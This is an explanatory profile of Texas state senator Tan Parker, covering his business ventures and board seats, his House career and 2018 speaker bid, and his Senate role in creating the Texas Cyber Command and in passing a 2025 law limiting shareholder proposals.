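# Tan Parker: business career and record in the Texas Legislature

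## Who is Tan Parker, and what is Parker's business background?

Tan Parker (born 1971) is a businessman and Republican state senator from Flower Mound, Texas, a suburb northwest of Dallas. Parker represented District 63 in the Texas House of Representatives from January 2007 until joining the Senate in January 2023 as the member for District 12. That district covers all of Wise County and parts of Dallas, Denton and Tarrant counties, according to Dallas Innovates, a regional business news site. Parker's current term ends on January 9, 2029, according to *Tan Parker* in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

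Parker chaired the Texas House Republican caucus from 2015 to 2018 and has chaired the Senate Republican caucus since January 2025. The Republican legislators in each chamber elect their caucus chair to lead them. Some accounts call the job "majority leader," which can mislead readers who know the US Congress, because the lieutenant governor runs the Texas Senate.

### How the Texas Legislature works

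The Legislature has a House of 150 members and a Senate of 31. It meets in regular session for 140 days, starting in January of each odd-numbered year. The 2023 session ran from January 10 to May 29. Governors can call special sessions in between, and in 2013 Rick Perry called one thirty minutes after the regular session ended, according to Ballotpedia. If a bill has not passed when a regular session ends, its backers have to file it again two years later. The next regular session, the 90th, begins in January 2027.

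House members serve two-year terms, and senators normally serve four-year terms. After redistricting, all Senate seats are up for election at once, and senators then draw lots for a two-year or four-year term, which is why Parker ran in both 2022 and 2024.

The Texas Tribune's directory page *Texas Sen. Tan Parker* lists Parker's occupation as "Businessperson, entrepreneur" and a senator's salary as $7,200 a year. Few people can live on that salary, so most legislators keep other work. Parker has continued to work in business through nearly two decades as a lawmaker.

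A bill's author files it in the chamber where it starts, and its sponsor carries it through the other chamber. Often a member of the other chamber also files a matching bill, known as a companion, so that both chambers can work on the proposal at once. Committees frequently send forward a rewritten version, called a committee substitute, instead of the author's text. A legislator can therefore do a great deal for a law that has someone else's name on it, and a biography that credits a politician with "leading" a law may leave the actual role unclear.

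The lieutenant governor, a statewide elected official, presides over the Texas Senate and appoints its committees. Dan Patrick has held that office throughout Parker's time in the Senate, so a senator's committee seats partly reflect their standing with Patrick.

### Education

Parker earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Dallas, a Catholic university in Irving, in 1993 and now sits on its board of trustees. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles candidates' backgrounds, lists the subject as political philosophy. It also lists a master's degree in economics from the London School of Economics, and attendance at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, but no degree from there. Around the time of these studies, Parker interned in George H. W. Bush's White House and volunteered for the US Commerce Department in London.

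### The business career

Short biographies are the main public evidence for Parker's business career, but they are not all independent of one another. Vote Smart supplies most of the dates, and Ballotpedia cites Vote Smart for its own career entry, so it does not provide independent confirmation. Two companies that later put Parker on their boards also published biographies, Southland Holdings in *Southland Appoints Tan Parker to Its Board of Directors* (2025) and MazeBolt in a press release (2026). These describe Parker's earlier ventures in nearly the same words, which suggests a shared text, presumably one that Parker supplied.

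| Post | Dates | Who states it |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley Dean Witter | Before 1998, by inference | Southland Holdings, MazeBolt; Vote Smart under an older name |
| Regional vice president, Computer Sciences Corporation | 1998–2006 | Vote Smart; the two companies without dates |
| Chair, Texas Industrial Development Corporation or its infrastructure fund | 2004–2006 | Vote Smart; the two companies without dates |
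| Executive vice president, Tri Vac Limited | From 2006 | Vote Smart, repeated by Ballotpedia |
| Founder, Applied Business Strategies | No dates | Vote Smart and the two companies |
| Co-founder, MagnaSci Biotechnology Funds | No dates; possibly 2016 | The two companies |
| Co-founder, Septum Solutions | No dates | The two companies |

Morgan Stanley Dean Witter was a securities firm formed in 1997, when the investment bank Morgan Stanley merged with the owner of the stockbroker Dean Witter Reynolds. Vote Smart lists Parker's employer as Dean Witter Reynolds. The two names are compatible, since Parker could have joined the broker before the merger. Vote Smart also lists the job as current, which is clearly out of date. None of these biographies gives a job title.

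Parker worked for about eight years in the Financial Services Group of Computer Sciences Corporation, a large American information technology contractor. The group sold software and outsourced computing to insurers and banks. The job ended in the year Parker first won a House seat. Its dates are better documented than those of Parker's other private-sector jobs, though they come from Vote Smart alone.

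Parker's post at the Texas Industrial Development Corporation overlapped with the last two of those years. Vote Smart lists Parker as chair of the corporation, while Southland and MazeBolt list Parker as chair of its "infrastructure investment fund." In Texas, an industrial development corporation is usually a nonprofit that a public body sets up to finance business projects, and the name suggests that this was a similar organization. None of the biographies says how large the fund was or what it paid for.

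Tri Vac Limited is the most obscure entry. Neither Vote Smart nor Ballotpedia explains what the firm did, and neither Southland nor MazeBolt mentions it. It is also missing from Southland Holdings' *Definitive Proxy Statement (DEF 14A)* (2026), which the company sent shareholders before its annual meeting. Federal securities rules require a company to describe a board nominee's business experience over the previous five years, so the omission is weak evidence that the job had ended, or shrunk to very little, by about 2021. Vote Smart still lists the job as current, but that may be out of date, since it also lists Dean Witter Reynolds as current.

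Parker's connection to Applied Business Strategies is better supported, because every biography except Ballotpedia's mentions the firm and the proxy statement lists him as its president at the time. Judging by its name, it may be a consulting firm, but none of these sources describes what it sells or to whom.

MagnaSci is the only early venture for which there is some outside evidence. Fundable's *MagnaSci Ventures*, an investor directory entry, describes a Houston venture capital firm, founded in 2016, that backs young life-science companies and has made five investments. It is probably the same business under a slightly different name. Another directory entry, TeaserClub's *MagnaSci Ventures*, lists fewer than ten staff and names Cooper Collins and Brian Dorsey, but not Parker, as founders. Such directories are often incomplete, so the entry doesn't settle whether Parker was a co-founder.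 If the match is right, the firm started while Parker chaired the House committee on investments and financial services.

For Septum Solutions there is only the label "med-tech," which both companies use without naming a product.

Southland's 2026 proxy statement is only slightly better evidence for Parker's early ventures than its 2025 press release, even though a company is legally liable for false statements in a proxy statement. The 2026 biography repeats the press release almost word for word and adds no dates, so its account of those ventures presumably still depends on what Parker told the company.

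### Two board seats taken while in office

Parker's board work is much better documented. Southland Holdings, a company in Grapevine, Texas, listed on NYSE American, builds bridges, tunnels, pipelines and water plants. It appointed Parker to a vacant board seat effective May 19, 2025, two weeks before that year's regular legislative session ended. Parker chairs the nominating and governance committee, which looks for new directors and reviews the company's conduct rules. The board classes Parker as independent, meaning free of ties to management that would interfere with a director's judgment. This independence matters because Southland attributes 51.4 percent of its shares to Frank Renda, its chief executive and acting chairman.

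Southland paid Parker $61,250 in cash and $29,998 in stock for the part of 2025 after the appointment. The total, $91,248, is more than twelve times the legislative salary. In June 2025 the board raised the annual cash retainer for outside directors from $75,000 to $120,000 and added $5,000 for the chair of Parker's committee, so Parker would receive $125,000 in cash for a full year at those rates. Parker's 7,957 shares, well under one percent of the company, were worth about $26,400 at the closing price for 2025. Southland disclosed that Parker's Form 3, the report of shareholdings that new directors must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, was filed late. The board nominated Parker in April 2026 for another one-year term.

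Some of Southland's work comes from the boom in AI and cloud computing. Southland Holdings' *Southland Receives Notice to Proceed on $118 Million of Projects* describes a $48 million job laying chilled-water pipes to cool a data center for a private client in the Southwest. The projects also included a $40 million pump station expansion for the Coastal Water Authority, a public body in Texas. In November 2026, two Southland subsidiaries won more data center contracts and a $34 million tunnel contract, according to Baystreet.ca's *Southland Jumps on Tunnel Project*.

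MazeBolt, a cybersecurity firm in Ramat Gan, Israel, announced Parker's appointment on July 22, 2026. Its product tests customers' defenses against distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. The product runs thousands of simulated attacks on a customer's live systems, without interrupting them, to find gaps in the defenses. The company did not disclose directors' pay in its announcement.

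### What Texas law requires

Texas legislators may have outside business interests. Chapter 572 of the Texas Government Code, *Personal Financial Disclosure, Standards of Conduct, and Conflict of Interest*, makes it state policy that an officer may not have an interest, or engage in a business or professional activity, "in substantial conflict with the proper discharge" of public duties. A paid board seat therefore breaches this general standard only if it substantially conflicts with the duties of the office.

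Texas legislators must file a sworn *Personal Financial Statement* with the Texas Ethics Commission every year. The form has separate parts for occupational income, retainers, stock, loans, real property, interests in businesses, and gifts. Filers report many items in ranges. Under section 572.023 of the Texas Government Code, *Contents of Financial Statement in General*, a legislator names each company whose stock he or she holds but gives only a category for the number of shares. Legislators must also report interest, dividends, royalties and rents from any source that brings in more than $500. These rules cover Parker's Southland shares and would cover any stake in Applied Business Strategies or MagnaSci, so his statements are a good place to check the undated entries in his biographies.

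These statements have not always been easy to get. The Texas Tribune's *A Smorgasbord of Disclosure, Online for the First Time* (2015) reported on a Senate amendment to put lawmakers' statements online, which some senators opposed because they said it would expose their families to kidnappers. According to *Campaign Finance*, an undated page by the advocacy outlet Reform Austin, state law still did not require online publication, and citizens had to file a records request. Reform Austin filed such requests itself and posted the statements it received.

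Parker's board work and lawmaking involve some of the same subjects. Parker wrote Senate Bill 1964, the 2025 law on how Texas state agencies and local governments may use AI, and worked on the bills behind the Texas Cyber Command and the state's new stock exchanges. Southland cited AI, cybersecurity and capital markets among Parker's legislative credentials when it appointed Parker to its board. MazeBolt went further and credited Parker with having "led the charge" for the Cyber Command, a state agency that defends against the kind of threat MazeBolt's products address. Dallas Innovates reported that Parker would serve on Southland's board in a personal capacity, separate from legislative duties.

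## What did Parker do in the Texas House from 2007 to 2023?

### Winning District 63

Parker nearly lost his first election. In 2006 Mary Denny, the Republican who held District 63, gave up the seat, and five Republicans ran to replace her. Parker came first with 1,989 votes, or 24.6 percent, according to The Texas Tribune's *2006 Primary Elections*. Anne Lakusta, president of the Lewisville school board, was 78 votes behind him, and Ricky Grunden finished 45 votes behind her. Since nobody had a majority, Parker and Lakusta went to a runoff on April 11.

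Lakusta led the early vote in the runoff by 246 votes. Parker overcame that lead on election day and won by 48 votes out of 6,356, according to the unofficial count in the Texas Secretary of State's *Race Summary Report* (2006). The Texas Tribune's *2006 Primary Runoff Elections* lists one more vote for Lakusta. No other party ran a candidate in November, so the runoff decided who would represent the district.

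Parker won all of his later House races easily. According to Ballotpedia, he was unopposed in the 2010 and 2016 general elections and won at least 67 percent of the vote in the others. He also had no Republican primary opponent from 2010 to 2020.

### The break with Joe Straus

Texas House members elect a speaker, who names the committee chairs. Members can claim some committee seats by seniority, but the speaker fills the rest. Opposing a sitting speaker is therefore risky for anyone who wants a chairmanship.

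On November 12, 2010, Parker dropped his support for House Speaker Joe Straus, a San Antonio Republican, and endorsed Ken Paxton of McKinney, later the state's attorney general, according to The Daily Texan's *North Texas Republican joins state House speaker race* (2010). That month's elections had expanded the Republican majority from 76 seats to 74 to about two to one, and some conservatives wanted a more conservative speaker than Straus. Warren Chisum of Pampa was already challenging Straus when Paxton joined the race on November 11.

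Eighteen Republican committee chairs responded with a letter backing Straus. According to Hu (2010), the letter affirmed their support for a voter ID law, conservative district maps and an end to "sanctuary cities," much the same agenda Paxton was promising. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether Straus could be trusted to pass it.

Paxton had little chance of winning. The Austin Chronicle's *On the Lege* (2010) counted only two House Republicans, Parker and Jodie Laubenberg, as Paxton supporters, both from neighboring areas. Parker was on the executive committee of the House Republican caucus at the time, so his support for Paxton was a defection by one of the caucus's leaders. Straus won 70 of 100 votes in the caucus's straw poll on January 10, 2011, according to The Texas Tribune (2011). Chisum gave up the next morning, and Straus remained speaker.

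It's hard to tell whether the episode hurt Parker. The Texas Tribune's *House Committees Named* (2011) doesn't list him as a chair, but he was only starting his third term and might not have received a chairmanship anyway. Straus did make him vice chair of the Rules and Resolutions Committee, and two years later promoted him to chair of the Corrections Committee, which covers the state prison system. Parker said he "really didn't" expect it in The Texas Tribune's *Straus Makes House Committee Assignments* (2013).

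### Committee work

The Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2007) and *Committee Appointments by Committee* (2015) list Parker's committees for those two sessions. *Flower Mound lawmaker named chair of House Republican Caucus*, an article in the local newspaper The Cross Timbers Gazette, lists two panels besides his standing committees in 2013. The evidence for 2009 is poor. *House Transportation Committee*, a page on the legislative tracking site Legiplex, puts Parker on a technology and economic development committee, but the text appears to be machine-written and calls him a senator fourteen years before he became one.

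| Session | Committees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 80th (2007) | Human Services; State Affairs; Local and Consent Calendars | Texas House of Representatives |
| 81st (2009) | Possibly Technology, Economic Development and Workforce | Legiplex |
| 82nd (2011) | Corrections; Rules and Resolutions (vice chair); Urban Affairs; a joint committee on eligibility for health and human services | Ballotpedia |
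| 83rd (2013) | Corrections (chair); Land and Resource Management; panels on criminal procedure and human trafficking | The Texas Tribune; The Cross Timbers Gazette for the two panels |
| 84th (2015) | Investments and Financial Services (chair); Redistricting; Ways and Means; a select committee on state and federal power | Texas House of Representatives |
| 85th (2017) | Investments and Financial Services (chair); International Trade and Intergovernmental Affairs; Redistricting | Ballotpedia |

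The Investments and Financial Services Committee had seven members and dealt with bills on banks, credit unions, lending, securities, state and local government debt, and privacy and identity theft. It also had jurisdiction over the state's financial regulators, including the Department of Banking and the State Securities Board, according to the House rules reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Investments & Financial Services Committee, Texas House of Representatives*. Parker knew part of this field from eight years at Computer Sciences Corporation, and he returned to it in 2021 with bills on blockchain and virtual currency.

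By then Parker no longer ran the committee. The House had combined its work with the pensions committee's, and Jim Murphy of Houston chaired the new committee in 2019, according to Community Impact's *Here are the House committees Katy area lawmakers will serve on* (2019).

### Leading the House Republicans

Parker's colleagues elected him chair of the House Republican caucus for the 84th Legislature and again for the 85th. The Senate Republican caucus, which Parker now chairs, describes both elections as unanimous in its biography *Senator Tan Parker*. The House caucus's bylaws, as summarized in The Cross Timbers Gazette's *Rep. Parker re-elected chairman of the Texas House Republican Caucus*, make it responsible for policy research, briefings, publicity and help with members' bills. The chair presides over the caucus, speaks for it and appoints some of its officers.

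A caucus chair has much less power than the speaker. The chair doesn't appoint House committees, and the Calendars Committee decides which bills reach the floor, so the chair relies mainly on persuasion.

In 2015 the House and Senate fought over how to cut taxes. The Senate, under Dan Patrick, had a $4.6 billion plan centered on property tax relief. Dennis Bonnen, who chaired the House's tax-writing committee, Ways and Means, responded by devising a $4.9 billion plan to cut the sales tax and the franchise tax, which businesses pay. Parker sat on that committee, and under Parker's leadership 90 of the 98 House Republicans declared that they preferred a sales tax cut to the Senate's proposal. The two chambers eventually agreed on a budget with $3.8 billion in tax relief. The magazine Texas Monthly judged that Patrick got some but not all of what he wanted, partly because the House supported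 Bonnen. The caucus vote had shown that support publicly.

Texas Monthly named Parker one of the ten best legislators of that session, partly because of the tax vote. The magazine also reported that Parker pressed for votes on issues that Republican members could use in their next campaigns, and had caucus staff work on members' individual bills. An unnamed senior Republican called Parker "by far the best caucus chair we've had."

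The other reasons concerned Parker's dealings with Democrats and with people back home:

- Parker helped Elliott Naishtat, a Democrat, rescue a bill to maintain state health care for juvenile offenders. The House passed it 140–0.
- Parker worked with another Democrat, Senfronia Thompson, on legislation against human trafficking.
- Parker broke with most Republicans and voted against a bill to overturn the city of Denton's ban on hydraulic fracturing, the method of extracting oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock.

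Texas Monthly presented the fracking vote as a vote with Parker's constituents, and it may have matched opinion in the area. But The Cross Timbers Gazette's list of places in District 63 leaves out Denton, the city whose ban was at stake, so most of Parker's constituents probably lived near the city rather than in it. The vote therefore shows independence from the party more clearly than obedience to the district.

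The magazine did not name the trafficking legislation or say which of the two was its author. The Gazette's 2017-session article also cites no bill when it credits Parker with past "legislative successes" on abuse prevention, teenage homelessness and public safety. These accounts are decent evidence of what Parker worked on, but not of which laws Parker wrote.

### The conservative critics

Texas Monthly says it looks for lawmakers who cooperate, regardless of ideology, when it picks its list. Empower Texans, a conservative advocacy group, wanted a caucus chair who would fight the House leadership, and it judged Parker harshly.

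Near the end of the 2017 regular session, its president, Michael Quinn Sullivan, called Parker "ineffectual." The Texas Monitor's *Tan Parker keeping reasons for House Speaker bid close to vest* quotes Sullivan's charges that Parker would not fight for school choice or for "a real ban on sanctuary cities," and stayed silent while House leaders let the party's priorities die. Sullivan also accused Parker of defending a decision that helped Democrats drag out debate and use up the time left for other bills.

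In August 2017, after a special session, Sullivan blamed Parker for weakening a bill on government spending, which then died on a procedural objection. Charlie Geren, an ally of Straus, blamed Parker for failing to steer the bill through correctly. Sullivan said Straus's team had killed the bill and "played" Parker "the fool."

Some of this criticism seems misdirected, because a caucus chair could not set the House calendar or rule on procedural objections. But the chair was the caucus's official spokesman, so the complaint that Parker didn't speak up is fair to raise. In 2010 Parker had been one of the few Republicans willing to defy Straus, yet by 2017 conservatives were accusing him of deferring to Straus too much.

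Scorecards show a similar change, though its size varies among them. Fiscal Index's *State Rep. Tan Parker* grades Parker from A to F on taxes, spending and related matters. The Texas Monitor attributed the Fiscal Responsibility Index to Empower Texans, so the failing grade for 2017 and the word "ineffectual" aren't independent judgments. Items on Parker's page include repeal of the franchise tax, a strict spending limit and a ban on taxpayer-funded lobbying. The page marks many of them as "leadership" credits with no recorded House vote, which suggests the index also rewards members for promoting bills its compilers like.

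Young Conservatives of Texas' *State Rep. Tan Parker* gives scores, apparently out of 100, from an activist group that backed Paxton for speaker in 2010.

A third measure compares members' votes with each other's rather than with an advocacy group's list of desired bills. Mark Jones, a political scientist at Rice University, ranks House members this way every two years. In March 2018 The Texas Monitor reported that Parker was 47th most conservative on Jones's list. The Texas Tribune's unsigned *Liberal-Conservative Ranking and Score of Texas House Representatives* for 2015 places Parker 108th of 148 members counting from the liberal end, or 41st most conservative.

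| Session | Fiscal Index | Young Conservatives of Texas | Conservative rank by votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | B+ | 92 | |
| 2009 | A | 94 | |
| 2011 | A+ | 80 | |
| 2013 | C | 73 | |
| 2015 | C- | 64 | 41st |
| 2017 | F | 63 | 47th |
| 2019 | F | 77 | |
| 2021 | F | 80 | |
| 2023 (Senate) | F | 77 | |

Parker's fiscal grade was highest in the session after the break with Straus and dropped sharply in the 2013 session, when Straus made Parker a chair. The Young Conservatives' ratings were lowest in the two sessions when Parker led the caucus and rose by 14 points in the next one. That timing fits the idea that leadership jobs led Parker to move toward House leaders' positions. But the fiscal grade never recovered, so leading the caucus can't fully explain the F's.

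The decline looks less dramatic in the vote-based rankings. In 2017 Parker ranked 47th in a caucus of 95, almost exactly in the middle, and in 2015 he was slightly to the right of the middle. Phil King, another Republican who wanted to be speaker, ranked 48th on Jones's list and scored 59 on the fiscal index to Parker's 57. Parker's voting record was therefore ordinary for a House Republican in 2017, and his F probably reflects the index's low scores for House Republicans in general as much as anything particular to him. These rankings are relative, though, so they can't show whether the whole caucus had moved.

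### The 2018 campaign for speaker

Straus decided to retire, creating the first open race for speaker in nearly thirty years. Parker entered it on March 8, 2018, two days after the party primaries, and stepped down as caucus chair. King and John Zerwas of Richmond were already running.

About three months earlier, while Parker was leading the caucus, its 95 members had unanimously agreed to vote together for whichever candidate for speaker won two-thirds of the caucus. Together they could elect a speaker without any Democratic votes, so a candidate now had to be acceptable to most Republicans, including those who disliked Straus.

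This seemed to suit a candidate from the middle of the party. Jones thought Parker and King were the most likely of the three to satisfy both conservatives and moderates, and noted that a caucus chair already did some of a speaker's work. Even Cary Cheshire of Empower Texans, who called Parker "a little too skittish," said the new process made the path easier for Parker or King.

Parker made little public use of these advantages. The press release announcing his candidacy promised "a unified effort" and cited his record as caucus chair but did not explain what he would do as speaker. He gave no interviews about the bid and declined to answer The Texas Monitor's written questions.

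Soon after the November election, King and Four Price of Amarillo withdrew from the race for speaker on a Sunday and endorsed Bonnen, who wrote the 2015 sales tax plan. Parker did the same the next day, according to The Cross Timbers Gazette's *Tan Parker ends campaign for speaker of Texas House*, calling Bonnen "a close friend" who shared his vision for the state. Bonnen became speaker in January 2019. Parker served two more terms in the House but did not chair the caucus again.

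## What has Parker done in the Texas Senate since 2023?

### Elections, committees and the caucus

Parker moved to the Senate after Jane Nelson, a Republican who had served there since 1993, gave up the District 12 seat. He won the 2022 Republican primary with 71 percent of the vote and the November election by about 23 points, a smaller margin than in any contested general election of his House career. He won reelection in 2024 to a full four-year term, and The Texas Tribune lists the seat as next up for election in 2028.

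For the 2025 session, Parker was vice chair of the Criminal Justice and Veteran Affairs committees and a member of Education K-16, Natural Resources and State Affairs. The Criminal Justice post fit his experience as chair of the House Corrections Committee. He had no seat on Business and Commerce, which handled the bill creating the Texas Cyber Command, so he could explain the bill to that committee and negotiate over it but could not vote on it there. The roll call in the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 150* (2025) does not include Parker among the eleven members voting.

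Parker has chaired the Senate Republican caucus since January 2025. The Texas Senate has no official majority leader, and the lieutenant governor refers bills to committees and decides which senators may bring them up for debate. The caucus chair's job is mostly to keep Republicans together, which mattered a good deal in 2025. Nearly every bill reaches the Senate floor by a vote to take it up out of order, which required 18 senators. Republicans held 20 of the 31 seats, so they could lose no more than two of their own members and still bring up a bill without Democratic votes.

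### What the Texas Cyber Command does

Governor Greg Abbott made a state cybersecurity agency an emergency item in 2025, which allowed legislators to vote on the bill during the first sixty days of the session. Hackers had already attacked public bodies in Parker's region. Community Impact reported that a ransomware attack hit the city of Dallas in 2023, and that hackers demanded $700,000 from the Tarrant Appraisal District in March 2024 to restore access to its data.

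The Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) handled the state's cybersecurity at the time, alongside its main work of technology and procurement. The case for House Bill 150, as the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) puts it, was that the threat had grown enough to need an agency that did nothing else. The bill gave DIR until December 31, 2026, to hand over its statewide cybersecurity work and the employees who mainly did it. The transfer includes:

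- the duties of the state's chief information security officer, which pass to the chief of the new command;
- the certification of cybersecurity training courses for state and local employees;
- the state's network security system, which has its own chapter of Texas law.

HB 150 also created a threat intelligence center that watches for attacks and warns possible targets, an incident response unit that helps contain attacks and restore systems, and a digital forensics laboratory that preserves evidence and tries to work out who was responsible. At least every two years, state agencies other than universities must undergo a security assessment and a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

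HB 150 also extended training requirements to every official and employee with access to a government body's information systems. Previously, the requirements covered state and local employees who used a computer for at least a quarter of their duties.

The command can also serve local governments and private operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, dams and power plants, if they sign a contract. Parker told senators that basic threat intelligence and an annual training course would be free and that local governments could pay for further services.

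### Who wrote House Bill 150?

In *Texas Cyber Command safeguards the Lone Star state*, a column for The Cross Timbers Gazette, Parker (2025) claims "to author and lead the passage of House Bill 150." The claim of authorship is wrong, as the bill's official text lists Representative Giovanni Capriglione as the lead author and Parker as the Senate sponsor. *HB 150*, an analysis by Texas Policy Research, a group that favors limited government, lists four more House members as authors.

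Parker wrote Senate Bill 2176 as a companion to HB 150. He filed it on March 10, 2025, one day before Capriglione filed the House bill, according to LegiScan's *TX SB2176* (2025). It went to the Business and Commerce Committee two weeks later and died there without a hearing because the Senate worked on the House bill instead. Industry Insider's *State Sen. Tan Parker Receives Bob Bullock Award* credits Parker with having "authored legislation" to establish the command. That is literally true of SB 2176, but most readers would take it to mean the law that passed.

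The claim that Parker led the bill's passage is better supported, at least in the Senate. He defended the bill at a hearing that lasted more than three hours, explained the rewritten version to the committee and offered the only Senate floor amendment. Part of that amendment removed a requirement that the command's chief take DIR's advice when making rules.

### The objections and the Senate's rewrite

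The House passed HB 150 by 130 votes to 13 on April 16, 2025, according to LegiScan's *TX HB150* (2025). The 133-to-12 tally in Government Technology comes from the preliminary vote the day before.

Senators were more doubtful. The fullest accounts of their hearings come from Citizen Portal, a site that uses AI to summarize videos of public meetings. Its summaries are useful for what people said, but they sometimes differ from the bill's text, which is the better guide to what changed.

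Citizen Portal's *Senate committee hears debate on bill to create Texas Cyber Command* (2025) describes the hearing on May 20. The House version of the bill made the command part of the University of Texas System and attached it to the University of Texas at San Antonio for administration. Several senators asked why a university should be in charge of the state's cyber defenses. One of them, Phil King, who had run against Parker for House speaker in 2018, was "very uncomfortable" with the idea.

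Senators also worried that the command could use its emergency powers to avoid competitive purchasing. They asked whether it might pay ransoms, and Parker said he did not intend it to. Senator Nathan Johnson, a Dallas Democrat, objected to a clause that let the command take private gifts, saying it "smells grift and corruption." Parker agreed to work on an amendment to tighten the clause or remove it.

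Six days later the committee approved a substitute in King's name by 11 votes to 0. The Texas Legislature's *House Bill 150 Senate Amendments Section-by-Section Analysis* sets the two versions side by side:

| Subject | House version | Senate version, now law |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Part of the University of Texas System | Separate state agency |
| Chief | Serves at the governor's pleasure | Serves a two-year term |
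| Emergency purchases | Exempt from three purchasing rules | Same exemptions, with notice to the governor and budget board and a report to the state auditor within 90 days |
| Private gifts | May solicit and accept them from any entity | No change |
| Choice of products | No limit on the command's power | Command may not force public bodies to buy a particular system |
| Minimum standards | Apply to state agencies | Apply to state agencies and local governments |

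The rewrite resolved the complaint about university control but only part of the one about purchasing. One of the purchasing exemptions still lets the command skip the public notice that Texas normally requires for contracts above $25,000, but an auditor will now see the justification afterward. Parker offered to change the gift clause Johnson objected to, but it remains word for word in the Texas Government Code's *Chapter 2063. Texas Cyber Command*.

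Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances substitute to create standalone Texas Cyber Command* (2025) quotes Parker telling the committee, "Independence removes any doubt about chain of command." His own SB 2176 would also have put the command inside the university system, so the statement suggests that he had accepted the senators' main point.

Texas Policy Research urged legislators to vote no unless they amended the bill, arguing that a large new agency could compete with private cybersecurity firms and gather sensitive data without enough privacy protection. The Senate version keeps existing confidentiality laws in force, but it doesn't include the privacy policy or market study the group wanted.

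The full Senate passed the bill 31–0 on May 27. The House accepted the changes 115–21 two days later, a narrower margin than in April, and Abbott signed the bill on June 2.

### What it costs

The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) puts the cost of the command, under the version that became law, at $138.7 million through August 2027, and its yearly figures total about $349 million over five years. More than half of the first year's $68.5 million is for contractors, because the board expected the command to need specialist skills that DIR's existing contracts did not cover. The usual figure of $135.5 million over two years comes from the board's estimate for the House version.

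Neither two-year total includes the cost of a building. Under the House version, the University of Texas System planned to spend $60.4 million on a San Antonio site, using an endowment that supports public universities. The Senate settled the argument over control by removing the system from the bill. That left it unclear which agency would provide the site and who would pay for the headquarters, so the board said it could not determine the cost.

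It also gave other San Antonio institutions a chance to take part. *Texas Bill Leaves UTSA's Role in Cyber Command Unclear*, a San Antonio Express-News report in Government Technology, named Port San Antonio, a technology campus in the city, as one possible site. The port's chief executive guessed that legislators had found it awkward to put a state agency inside a university system, which fits what senators had said at the hearing. Parker and Capriglione did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

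### How far the command has got

Abbott appointed Timothy "TJ" White, a retired Navy vice admiral, as the command's first chief in September 2025. His term ends on February 1, 2027, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints White As Chief Of Texas Cyber Command* (2025). The governor will have to reappoint him or choose a successor early in the next regular session, and the Senate will have to confirm the choice.

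Texas Cyber Command took over DIR's cybersecurity staff and functions on March 1, 2026, ten months before the legal deadline, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Outlines Cybersecurity Transition to Texas Cyber Command*. DIR kept a small team for its own security and another to check its vendors. In May, DIR was still helping the command with personnel, computing and purchasing, and the command planned to do without that help by the end of the year.

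In a letter of January 20, 2026, Abbott (2026) also made the command the lead agency for adding to the state's list of prohibited technologies, the apps and equipment that Texas treats as security risks.

Hiring has been slower. The Texas Cyber Command's *Agency Strategic Plan* (2026) reports 48 employees in May 2026, 32 of them from DIR, and projects 122 by August 2027. The budget board's cost estimate had assumed 130 new positions by then, plus about 27 transfers from DIR, so the planned workforce is roughly a fifth smaller than estimated. The command thinks it will eventually need about 180 people and warns that staff shortages could limit its services and delay new projects.

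White told a House committee in August 2026 that the threat intelligence center and an organization for sharing information about attacks were running. The forensics laboratory was not finished, and the command was working with UTSA on where to put it and how to staff it, according to Industry Insider's *Cyber Command Chief Outlines Progress, Plans for Legislature*. White also said a limited survey of web traffic leaving state systems found some of it going to North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. The command wants to turn that survey into continuous monitoring. White also hopes companies will have AI models check their code for flaws before they bid for state contracts.

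In practice the university has kept much of its role. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026) lists the agency's headquarters at a UTSA building in downtown San Antonio. It announces a federal pilot that will offer Texas water utilities security assessments and help with repairs. On December 4, 2026, Newsroom America reported that the command was helping the state's environmental agency recover from a widespread computer outage.

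The command is operating but is not yet complete. Most of the evidence for its progress comes from its own statements and its chief's testimony, which don't measure whether Texas governments have become harder to attack. The law abolishes the command on September 1, 2031, unless the Legislature votes to keep it.

### Stock exchanges and shareholder proposals

In his other major project of 2025, Parker tried to persuade companies to incorporate in Texas and list their shares there. The state where a company incorporates supplies most of the law on relations between its managers and shareholders, and many large American companies choose Delaware wherever they are located. Companies choose separately which stock exchange investors will trade their shares on. That exchange is usually in New York, but new ones were setting up in Dallas.

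On February 3, 2025, Parker filed what his office called the "Texas Capital Markets Package," according to Capitol Releases, an archive of legislators' press releases. It consisted of Senate Bills 1056, 1057 and 1058 and a proposed constitutional amendment, Senate Joint Resolution 50. Parker was the author of SB 1057, the measure that matters most to investors. Abbott had signed it by May 20.

SB 1057 lets certain companies limit shareholder proposals, the resolutions that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. These often ask for a report on a subject such as climate risk or political spending, or for a change in how the board works. The law applies to Texas corporations with shares on a national exchange, provided that they also have their main office in Texas or list on an approved Texas exchange. A company has to opt in through its governing documents. After that, an investor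 or group of investors who want to make a proposal must:

- own voting shares worth at least $1 million, or 3 percent of the company's voting shares;
- have held them for at least six months before the meeting, and keep them until it ends;
- solicit support from the holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power.

Meeting either ownership test is enough. The $1 million test is the easier one at any company worth more than about $33 million. At a company worth $10 billion, for example, 3 percent would be $300 million. The limits do not apply to nominations for the board.

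The federal rule is much easier for small investors to meet. Under thresholds the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, an investor who had held $2,000 of stock for three years could submit a proposal, and the company generally had to print it in its proxy statement. Supporters of limits like those in SB 1057 argue that people with tiny stakes use proposals to promote political causes at other shareholders' expense.

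Shareholder advocates object that the $1 million minimum shuts out nearly all individual investors and many small funds. The solicitation requirement may be the bigger obstacle. Investors can pool their shares to meet the minimum, but they would still have to pay to reach the holders of two-thirds of the votes, which at a large company can cost far more than drafting a proposal. The advocates' objection is strong for proposals about how a company is governed, since small shareholders have few other ways to put such questions to a vote. Investors would still have some influence, because they can vote against directors or sell their shares.

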